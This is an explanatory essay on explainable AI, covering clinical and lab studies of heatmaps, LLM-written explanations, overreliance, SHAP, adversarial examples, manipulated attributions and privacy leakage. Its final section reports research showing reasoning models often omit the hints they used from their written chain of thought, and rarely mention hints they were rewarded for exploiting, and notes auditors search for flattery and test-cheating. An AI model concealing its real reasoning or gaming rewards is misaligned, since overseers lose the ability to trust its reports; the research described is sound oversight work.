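Jin and colleagues think the heatmaps didn't help doctors decide whether a prediction was wrong because a heatmap marks a region without giving a reason or describing a clinical feature. They don't blame inaccurate heatmaps, since they had compared 16 methods and chosen the one that most truthfully reflected the model's decisions. About two-thirds of the neurosurgeons asked for an explanation in fewer than 30% of cases, though they were more likely to want one when they disagreed with the AI.

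Their trust in the AI rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw its test results, before they had used it. After they had seen its predictions and heatmaps for 25 scans, their trust was 6.6. This suggests that disclosing a model's performance may increase trust more than explaining each output, as Shen would expect.

Explanations that name clinical features have done better. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, built a system that describes the features dermatologists use to tell melanomas from harmless moles and marks where they appear. 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with the system's predictions alone, then again with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant increase.

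The gain was roughly half an image per dermatologist; 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Because the dermatologists first saw the images with predictions alone, some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same images twice. The result is encouraging, but it would be more convincing if half the dermatologists had started with the explanations.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions by 17.5%. But their trust was almost the same whether the AI had marked a prediction as high-confidence or low-confidence, so it lacked what Lee and See call resolution.

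The format of an explanation can also affect trust separately from accuracy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 general practitioners 40 simulated cases of lung disease each, with diagnoses from a conversational AI. They varied how often the AI was wrong and whether its reasons appeared as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Highlighted text produced the most trust, decision trees took the least mental effort, and flowcharts took the longest to use. Format made no significant difference to accuracy.

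The AI's reliability did make a small difference. The doctors were right in 97.5% of cases with the more reliable version and 95.5% with the less reliable one. Scores that high left almost no room for a better format to improve them. Every doctor also saw an explanation in every case, so the experiment can't show whether having one helped.

### Explanations written by language models

With a heatmap, a doctor has to infer the reasons for a prediction, but a language model can write them out in fluent prose. Experiments on these written explanations have had mixed results.

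Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Some also saw an explanation, which the researchers had told the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

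None of the explanations changed people's accuracy, but people who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its predictions. Explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones, so people followed the AI more without getting better at judging its advice. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main result.

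Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a study of 240 people who judged used-car prices. The AI combined separate assessments of a car's photographs and its specifications. Some participants could see the two assessments, some could read an explanation, and others had all of this or none of it. Explanations improved the participants' decisions, but they did so by making people follow the AI's advice more, as in the last column of the invented example. This helped because the AI was right 75% of the time.

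Showing the two assessments also increased compliance, but only when the assessments agreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed, but participants apparently took agreement as a sign that the AI was right. Showing a disagreement, which might have prompted people to look more carefully, did not change their decisions.

The best results come from one of three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In that experiment, 80 people each answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI answered six of the ten questions correctly. Participants saw its answer alone or with an explanation by ChatGPT, an explanation by a human expert, or the AI's estimated probability for each option.

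| | Accepted the AI's correct answers | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With ChatGPT explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People shown ChatGPT's explanations did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so they were better at judging its answers. They were also the only group to do better than the AI, which scored 60%. But they still missed more than half its errors, and there were only 20 people in each group. The figures in the second column can't be compared with Schemmer and colleagues' switching rates because nobody answered alone first, so the figures include questions that people would have got right anyway.

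The same approach failed with visual puzzles, in which people had to find the missing piece of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing an explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation had not made them more accurate.

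In another experiment with such puzzles, people who read a language model's explanations accepted 84.2% of its correct answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its errors. People who saw probabilities instead recovered from 37.5% of its errors. The difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

Clinicians may be harder to persuade than the public. Digital Health Insights reports a study in which clinicians tended to resist explanations that conflicted with their own judgment. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with a language model's explanations and by 25.8% with predictions alone, but the difference was not significant. Expertise may have protected them from bad explanations, though the study showed no sign that good explanations helped more than predictions alone.

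### When explanations make checking cheaper

Cohen and colleagues' results make sense if explanations help mainly when people can easily check them. A reader can check an argument about a logic question against the question line by line, but it is harder to check a written description of a visual pattern against the picture.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, turn this idea into a theory of costs and benefits. They argue that people choose whether to engage with an explanation, and that accepting advice unchecked can be a reasonable way to save effort. In simplified form, suppose that *q* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *b* is what a person gains by catching an error, and *k* is the cost of checking. If checking always reveals an error, it is worthwhile when:

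*q* × *b* > *k*

For example, suppose someone thinks an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, and would gain 50 cents by correcting it. Checking is then worth 10 cents to them. If the effort of checking feels equivalent to losing 15 cents, they will accept the answer without checking. They would check if an explanation reduced that effort to the equivalent of 5 cents, or if the reward for a correct answer were a dollar. An explanation as hard to follow as the original problem would make no difference.

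Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. They varied the difficulty of the maze and of the explanation, and the payment for a right answer. All three affected how often people accepted wrong advice. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, people overrelied on the AI less often when its explanations were simpler than the task, and when a correct answer earned them more. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations had not made the AI's advice easy enough to check.

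The theory fits the clinical trials fairly well. A clinician who sees a heatmap still has to read the X-ray, so checking takes nearly as much effort as before. An explanation that names the features of a suspicious mole and marks where they are gives a dermatologist something specific to look for. For the same reason, a sepsis alert that named one reading to retake could help a nurse more than one that listed ten weighted factors.

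But explanations can also make it easier to accept advice without checking it. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. Explanations helped people finish faster but did not reduce the errors caused by relying too much on a machine, and sometimes increased them. People may have used the effort they saved to finish sooner instead of checking the advice.

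Leaving out part of an explanation might prevent this. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations, meant to make people think more for themselves, reduced overreliance on the AI's suggestions. This could be compatible with the finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues, even though a partial explanation leaves people more work to do. The part that remains may give people a starting point for checking without making the answer seem settled.

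The evidence behind an AI's answer may also be more useful for checking it than an explanation of the AI's reasoning. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more reported relying more on the AI, while people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less. This is only a correlation, and people who already doubted the AI may have been more likely to use the evidence.

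The same study suggests that questionnaires are a weak measure of reliance. People who said they relied on the AI followed its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

### How a better AI can make people less careful

The inequality implies that checking becomes less worthwhile as an AI becomes more accurate, because *q* falls. If the chance of an error in the earlier example were 5% instead of 20%, checking would be worth only 2.5 cents, so it would not be worthwhile even with the explanation that reduced its cost to 5 cents.

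In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua presents a formal model of the same tension, in which better AI gives people less reason to make an effort. The experiment that Buijsman cites tested this model and found that recruiters randomly given the better AI did worse. Harvard D3 explains that recruiters with the worse AI were less likely to choose the recommended candidate automatically.

This does not mean hospitals should buy less accurate models. Some improvements in accuracy will outweigh the loss of attention, and a hospital could keep staff alert in other ways, such as including test cases with known errors. Dell'Acqua varied the AI's accuracy rather than its explanations, so the experiment shows why attention matters but does not test whether explanations would restore it.

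### What reviews of many experiments find

The best-known summary is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. Mishra and colleagues report that it found people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. A combination can fail by this standard and still do better than the person alone. In the invented example, the doctor improves from 70 correct diagnoses to 76 with the AI's advice but no explanation, while the AI alone would have got 80. A hospital that isn't prepared to let software diagnose patients by itself may reasonably care more about the doctor's improvement.

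Mishra and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis led by Schemmer, which found that AI advice improved people's performance but that explanations added no further improvement on average. Later reviews suggest that some explanations help and others do harm, and that these effects cancel out in the average.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) examined 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. The methods tested, which included explanations, improved reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five, and had no explicit effect in six.

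Reviews of medical studies are more positive. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or ways of showing uncertainty. In 38 of these, researchers reported that the explanations made the AI easier to interpret and improved diagnostic accuracy. In 22, some of them among the 38, researchers found that the format mattered, and that some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely too much on the AI.

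These counts don't contradict the 2022 meta-analysis, because Strong and colleagues recorded the direction of each study's results, however small the effect. They warn against using such counts to estimate how well the systems work. They also cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians with AI seldom outperform both the AI alone and clinicians alone.

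The type of explanation may account for some of the variation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In several, explanations that showed similar cases or named clinical concepts were associated with both better decisions and better opinions of the system. Feature attributions such as heatmaps more often improved only the clinicians' opinions. This matches the difference between the melanoma study and the two heatmap studies. But Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence "methodologically fragile", and the drop in how often people stood firm after seeing examples is a reason not to assume that examples are safe.

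### What the experiments cannot show

Participants are often not the people who would use the system. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used novices. Someone who can barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one has little knowledge to help them catch an AI's mistake, whatever the explanation. Experienced nurses have much more, as Adam Hart showed when he noticed the dialysis catheter, but they may have less time to read explanations.

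Most of the experiments are also short. The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw six cases with AI and treated no real patients. By contrast, nurses who see sepsis alerts every day learn how often the alerts are wrong, get tired of them, and hear what happened to the patients afterwards. Strong and colleagues found that studies usually measured short-term performance on a task. Of the 26 studies on treatment and planning, only four measured patient outcomes.

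Asking people to decide alone before they see the AI's advice makes reliance easier to measure, but it may also reduce that reliance, because people may be more reluctant to give up an answer once they have committed to it. In most hospitals, a sepsis alert appears before the nurse has written down an opinion, so she might follow it more readily than someone in an experiment would.

Researchers often include many wrong predictions so that they have enough errors to study. Half the AI's advice was wrong in the hotel review experiment, and 40% was wrong in the logic experiment. This can make human judgment look more valuable than it would be in practice. If people with ChatGPT's explanations kept accepting 89.2% of correct answers and recovering from 47.5% of errors, their accuracy with an AI that was right a fraction *a* of the time would be:

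0.892*a* + 0.475(1 − *a*)

With the 60% accurate AI in the experiment, this gives 72.5%, well above the AI's own score. With a 90% accurate AI, it gives 85.0%, which is worse than accepting every answer. The break-even point is an AI accuracy of about 81%. People would probably behave differently with a more accurate AI, but Dell'Acqua's results suggest that they might not catch more of its errors.

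Buijsman's reply to disappointing results is that the explanations were too weak to make people understand the model, which may well be true of most of these experiments. The results for melanomas and logic questions are some evidence that better explanations can work. The clinical trials described above are little evidence for or against Rudin's proposal, because none of them compared an opaque model with an interpretable one.

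Calling Jabbour's heatmaps weak may be fair, but they did show that the model was relying on the wrong part of the body, and many clinicians could not use that information. Hospitals required to provide explanations now would probably provide something similar. These trials therefore give little support to a requirement that any explanation would satisfy, though a requirement for good explanations might be justified.

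The reply also cannot be tested if its supporters call an explanation weak only after it has failed to help. Researchers could avoid this by first checking that people understand an explanation, for instance by asking them to predict the model's output for new patients. They could then give the same people a mix of right and wrong advice and measure when they change their decisions and when they keep them. If people who passed the first test still did no better on the second, it would be much harder to blame the explanation.

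## Laboratory tests of explanations: accuracy, manipulation and leakage

An explanation that describes a model wrongly can mislead even a person who understands the explanation. Researchers can look for such errors without human participants by changing a model or its inputs and checking whether the explanation changes as it should. This work has exposed faults in several popular explanation methods. It has also shown that dishonest developers can manipulate explanations, and that explanations can reveal private data or the model itself.

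### How SHAP divides the credit

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the method that Babic and colleagues compared to splitting a taxi fare. SHAP uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. In a sepsis model, the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between a patient's risk score and the score of a reference patient.

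The method starts with the reference patient's readings, swaps in the real patient's readings one at a time, and notes how much the score changes at each swap. Because the order can matter, it averages over every possible order. The credit for an input *i* is:

*φ*(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S* is a group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the inputs in *S* have the real patient's values. The sum runs over every such group. The first bracket is the share of input orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to the group's score. With two inputs, the first bracket is always one half.

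Suppose two sepsis models use only temperature and blood pressure, and give the risk scores below, out of 100. The figures are invented. The reference patient has normal readings. (In practice, SHAP usually averages over many reference patients.)

| Temperature | Blood pressure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 10 | 10 |
| Fever | Normal | 20 | 35 |
| Normal | Low | 30 | 45 |
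| Fever | Low | 70 | 70 |

For a patient with a fever and low blood pressure, the first model adds 10 points for fever if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so fever's credit is the average, 25. Low blood pressure adds 20 or 50, for a credit of 35. In the second model, fever always adds 25 and low blood pressure always adds 35. A nurse would therefore see the same explanation from both models, with 25 points for fever and 35 for low blood pressure.

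Suppose the hospital raises an alert at 40 points, and the nurse suspects the thermometer is faulty. If the patient's temperature is actually normal, correcting it would lower the first model's score to 30 and clear the alert, but would lower the second model's score only to 45, leaving the alert in place. The nurse can't tell from the explanation which would happen.

The models differ because fever and low blood pressure interact in the first one, where having both adds 30 points beyond their separate effects. Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the inputs involved, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains. Each sign therefore gets 15 of the 30 points, and the explanation doesn't show that those points depend on having both.

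*Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that averaging can even hide an input's effect completely. Suppose taking a drug lowers the score by 20 points when blood pressure is normal and raises it by 20 when blood pressure is low. The two effects cancel in the average, so the drug gets no credit, although a patient with low blood pressure who takes it would score 20 points lower without it.

An input can also get credit for information that the other inputs already provide. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example in which one quantity influences a second, the second influences a third, and only the third directly affects the outcome. Once the third is known, the first adds no information about the outcome. The first still gets some credit because it would help predict the outcome if the other two were unknown.

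Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley rule is the only one of its type with these three properties: the credits add up to the model's output, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes more. These are good reasons to prefer it to an arbitrary rule, but they don't guarantee that it answers the nurse's question about the thermometer.

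With 20 inputs, the calculation has more than a million groups to score, so software estimates the result from a sample. The software also often assumes that inputs vary independently, so it scores combinations that no real patient has, such as an 80-year-old with a newborn's heart rate.

### Heatmaps from scrambled models

Many explanations of image models are heatmaps based on the gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Raw gradients often look like noise, so researchers developed methods that produce cleaner pictures. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether those pictures depended on the model at all.

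One test replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. Another trained a model on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. An explanation of what a model has learned should change substantially in both cases. If a heatmap stayed the same when the model was trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not have been explaining how the model linked scans to diagnoses.

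Gradients and GradCAM, a method that highlights broader regions, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, as their heatmaps did not change however many layers the researchers randomised. These heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained model. Someone who saw a neatly outlined bird might conclude that the model had recognised it, even though the outline came from the photograph.

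Integrated Gradients is a method that adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one. Its heatmaps still showed the bird after the team had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the heatmap values, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, were now unrelated to the original ones. A person judging by eye would probably have missed this.

Passing these tests shows that an explanation depends on the model, but not that it describes the model correctly. Failing them is also less conclusive than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation also passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. The task matters because heatmaps for a good model and a useless one may both highlight the object if a photograph contains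 only one. A hospital would therefore have to test an explanation method on its own model and its own kind of images rather than pick one from an approved list.

### Limits on what attributions can tell a user

The two invented sepsis models are a small example of a problem that affects every feature attribution method that is both "complete" and "linear", as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each input's score depends only on that input's own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

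The proof concerns questions about how a model behaves near a particular case, such as whether a higher income would help a loan applicant. Take any score that income might receive, and any way the model might respond to small changes in income. Bilodeau and colleagues show that some model has both that score and that response, provided the type of model is flexible enough, as most neural networks are. The same score is therefore compatible with a model that rewards higher income and one that penalises it. In terms of error rates:

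specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of ruling out one that is absent, both for the worst-case model. A coin toss gives 50% for each, which already reaches the limit.

This is a worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for models trained on real data. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one input at a time and reran the model to see whether the output was sensitive to that input and which direction of change raised it. Then they checked whether the attributions would have shown the same things. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tables, but every method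 was close to guessing on images.

These results matter because people have used attributions to answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that a rule had no effect on the measure of patients' survival. The rule may have had no effect, but a Shapley value of zero does not establish that.

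The theorem does not apply to simple linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly. It implies that SHAP's credits are poor evidence about what would happen if an input changed, not that SHAP calculates them wrongly.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs to answer it. One such question is whether an X-ray model responds to a watermark covering ten pixels. If the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect such a response more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. Answering the nurse's question about the thermometer would take one run.

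### The call to move beyond explainable AI

Some critics now want to stop giving users post hoc explanations. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that such explanations are the wrong basis for trust in complex models. Their criticism does not cover interpretable models or developers' use of attribution tools to find faults.

The logical part of their argument draws on Rudin's point that a perfect explanation could replace the model, and on Durán and Jongsma's objection that any other explanation only moves the problem to the explanation itself. But people can test an imperfect explanation by experiment, as Bilodeau and colleagues did, without needing another explanation.

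Their evidence about misleading attributions is stronger. A bank's model might use age only to correct another input that varies with age, even if age is unrelated to repayment. An attribution would still list age as important, and an applicant could easily conclude that the bank considers people her age a bad risk.

They also describe a language model that chose scanning protocols for brain patients. Removing the words that Integrated Gradients had highlighted made the model perform much worse, which suggests that the explanation was faithful. Yet experts found that the highlights often left out the clinically decisive words. The model may have relied on the wrong words, or the explanation may have omitted some of the right ones. Afroogh and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell which, so anyone who adds an explanation has to troubleshoot both the model and the explanation.

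Gradients and GradCAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, so the results do not support the conclusion, sometimes drawn from them, that explanation methods in general give the same answer whatever the model.

They want experts in each field to test systems and certify the results, which would replace explanations for users. They think this is especially important for AI agents, where several models call each other and outside tools. Explaining one model's output would reveal little about a failure that arose from the whole sequence of calls, so they also want tamper-resistant records of what the agents did.

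This is a good case against treating attributions as evidence that a system is safe. It is a weaker answer to Vredenburgh's argument that people need to know the reasons for decisions in order to defend their own interests. If a bank refused a woman a loan, a certificate would not help her find out why.

### Adversarial examples and patterns people cannot see

Explanations can also fail because a model relies on something that means nothing to people. The best evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model give a wrong answer. The attacks that Das and colleagues visualised produce adversarial examples.

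In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues investigated why such small changes work. They altered each picture in a training set so that an ordinary model would put it in a different class, and relabelled it with that class. The new labels looked wrong to a person, since a picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new model on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

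| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class always given the same new label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The last row is the most striking, because a model that relied on what a person could see in those training pictures would have learned the wrong answers. The new models must have learned from the alterations, which therefore contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns "non-robust features". They are useful for prediction, but an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change to the picture.

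This connects robustness to interpretability. Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation of a model can be both meaningful to people and faithful as long as the model relies on such patterns. A heatmap highlighting a dog's ears, for example, would leave out part of what the model had used. To get an explanation that is both meaningful and faithful, engineers would have to change how they train the model.

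*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the experiment but narrowed its conclusion, because it also identified adversarial examples that do not use predictive patterns. These exploit blind spots in one trained copy of a model and seldom fool other copies, so an adversarial example is not always a clue to what a model has learned. When the team randomly cropped, rotated or recoloured these blind-spot pictures, the model got about 86% of them right again, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label about 95% of the time. Weak attacks on ordinary models often exploited blind spots, while stronger ones mostly used predictive patterns.

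*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of the fragile patterns are closely linked to patterns people recognise, and so may be easier to interpret than they look. If so, a faithful explanation in terms people understand may be difficult but not impossible.

### Whether robust models are easier to understand

The usual defence is adversarial training. For each training example, the developer finds the small change that does most damage, and then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway:

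minimise over *θ*: average of [ maximum over *δ* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *x* is an input, *y* is its correct label, *δ* is a change within a set limit, and *L* measures the model's error. Training takes longer, may need more data, and can make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple example to show why robustness can reduce accuracy. In the example, one strong input matches the right answer 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak inputs each average +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. Each weak input has a standard deviation of 1, so it is nearly useless alone. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only about 0.01, so it falls on the correct side of zero more than 99% of the time.

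An attacker who shifts every weak input by 0.06 turns +0.03 into −0.03, and the average is then wrong more than 99% of the time. A model that used only the strong input would be 95% accurate with or without this attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this example any model with at least 99% ordinary accuracy can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. The robust model would also be far easier to explain, because it depends on one input instead of 10,000.

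In experiments they called exploratory, they found a hint of the same benefit in real image models. Gradients of ordinary models looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained models followed edges and other parts of the picture that people would consider relevant. Two years later, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of the field, noted that claims about robust models resembling human vision still rested mostly on visualizations like these, and that nobody had studied the question in depth with human subjects.

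*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation for why robust training can make a model's gradients more meaningful. An ideal classifier of cats and dogs would respond to the animal and ignore the background, so its gradient would highlight the animal. Robust training brings a model closer to this ideal by making it less sensitive to changes that don't affect the label. Gradients became more meaningful as robustness increased, up to a point, and then less meaningful when the model had begun to ignore relevant details too.

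*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared four of the best robust image classifiers with people. The researchers searched for pictures that two of the classifiers labelled differently with high confidence, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The majority view predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time, while the four models predicted it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance.

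The average agreement in that comparison had to be about 50%, because each choice agreed with exactly one of the two models. But none of the four models did clearly better than its rivals. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had played no part in choosing the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

Robust training therefore seems to bring models somewhat closer to human vision, but leaves a considerable gap. The evidence also comes almost entirely from images, so a hospital could not assume that a robust sepsis model would be easier for nurses to understand.

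### Making a biased model look fair

Unfaithful explanations are often unintentional, but a bank that discriminates has a reason to produce them deliberately. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a developer could do this. They built models that based decisions on race or another sensitive characteristic, while the explanations mostly attributed those decisions to harmless inputs.

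The two methods are vulnerable because they rely on a model's responses to artificial variations of a person's record, many of which resemble no real person. A model can treat those variations fairly and still discriminate against actual applicants, and an auditor who looked only at the explanations would approve it.

A developer may be able to manipulate an explanation without building a deceptive model. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that grouping an input's values differently can change how important SHAP makes it appear. For example, a lender could record age in brackets chosen to move it down the list of reasons for a decision. This would be hard to recognise as manipulation, because organisations often group ages for ordinary reasons.

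Explanations can also make a model look worse than it is. Afroogh and colleagues mention an explanation that suggested a criminal justice model depended on race, when it more likely depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data. Regulators who relied on attributions could therefore wrongly accuse a company as well as wrongly clear one.

The most promising defence is to test the model on real records. An auditor can change the sensitive characteristic in an application and see whether the decision changes. If a model discriminates through postcodes, changing the recorded race will have no effect, so the auditor also needs to compare outcomes across groups, as Krishnan suggests. The auditor must also confirm that the bank uses the model it submitted.

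### What explanations give away

A faithful explanation can help an attacker because it reveals how the model works. If a model just multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, its gradient is the list of weights. An attacker who saw only predictions would need many of them to work out the weights, but a single gradient explanation would reveal them all. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues showed in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019) that gradients also make simple neural networks much easier to copy.

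A copy of a model is useful to both competitors and attackers. Ilyas and colleagues note that adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, because both have learned similar fragile patterns. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on the copy, where nobody would notice the failed attempts, and then use it on the original.

Explanations can also leak private information about people in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick reported in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021) that gradient-based explanations can help someone infer whether a particular person's record was used to train a model. That can be a serious breach of privacy even if the record itself stays secret. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, for example, learning that a man's record was in the training data would reveal his diagnosis.

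An organisation can reduce these risks by limiting how many explanations each user can request, showing a few reasons without exact scores, or adding random noise. But each of these measures also makes explanations less informative for honest users. The compromise may be fairly easy for a sepsis alert, since a nurse needs to know which reading to retake and has little use for scores to two decimal places.

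### What a requirement would have to test

A heatmap from Guided Backpropagation would satisfy a rule that only required an explanation. To count explanations as evidence of safety, regulators would need to test at least the following for each system and each use.

| Possible failure | Test |
|---|---|
| The explanation doesn't depend on the model. | Randomise the weights in a copy of the model and check that the explanation changes substantially. |
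| It gives the wrong answer to the user's question. | State the question, predict the answer from the explanation, then run the model on altered inputs to see if the prediction was right. |
| It depends on arbitrary choices by the developer. | Repeat it with other reasonable reference patients and other ways of grouping the inputs. |
| It changes with trivial differences in the input. | Alter readings by less than the normal measurement error and check that the alert and its reasons stay the same. |
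| It hides discrimination. | Compare outcomes across groups on real records, using the version of the model that is in service. |
| It exposes patients or the model. | Have independent testers try to identify training records or copy the model, using only the explanations a user could get. |

Regulators would still have to decide what result is good enough, and the tests can conflict. A more detailed explanation may do better on the second test and worse on the last. An interpretable model would avoid the first two problems because staff or engineers could read the computation itself, but it could still discriminate, and publishing it would make it trivial to copy.

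Passing every test would not show that an explanation helps anyone, as Jin and colleagues' trial with neurosurgeons illustrates.

A hospital could answer some questions without attributions. If a nurse doubts a temperature reading, the software could rerun the model with a normal temperature and show her whether the alert would remain, which would help her decide whether to check the thermometer. The answer would be correct for that model because it comes from running the model, whereas she could only guess it from SHAP's 25 points for fever. Each answer would still reveal a little about the model, so the hospital would need to limit how many such questions an outsider could ask.

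## Reading the reasoning and internals of language models for safety

A sepsis model produces a risk score from a known list of readings. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text, operate other software and take on tasks their developers never planned for. No set of tests can cover all those tasks, so developers and auditors also look for evidence of how a model works. They want to find hidden faults, such as a tendency to flatter users or cheat on tests, before these cause harm.

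The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. Its paper *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes this kind of oversight at three stages: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. AISI expects the quality of this oversight to determine how far people can trust the systems. Specialists can therefore use interpretability to find faults and make a language model safer even if its users, whose trust is extrinsic, never see an explanation.

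Auditors have two main sources of insight into a language model. The first is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, called a "chain of thought". It is easy to read but may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The second is the model's activations, the numbers that its artificial neurons produce as it processes text. These are part of the computation itself, but auditors need special tools to interpret them.

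### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested written reasoning in a 2025 study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they gave two models multiple-choice questions and added hints of six kinds, such as an expert's supposed opinion. They then looked at cases where a hint had influenced the answer and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it:

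acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so longer reasoning is not necessarily more honest. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

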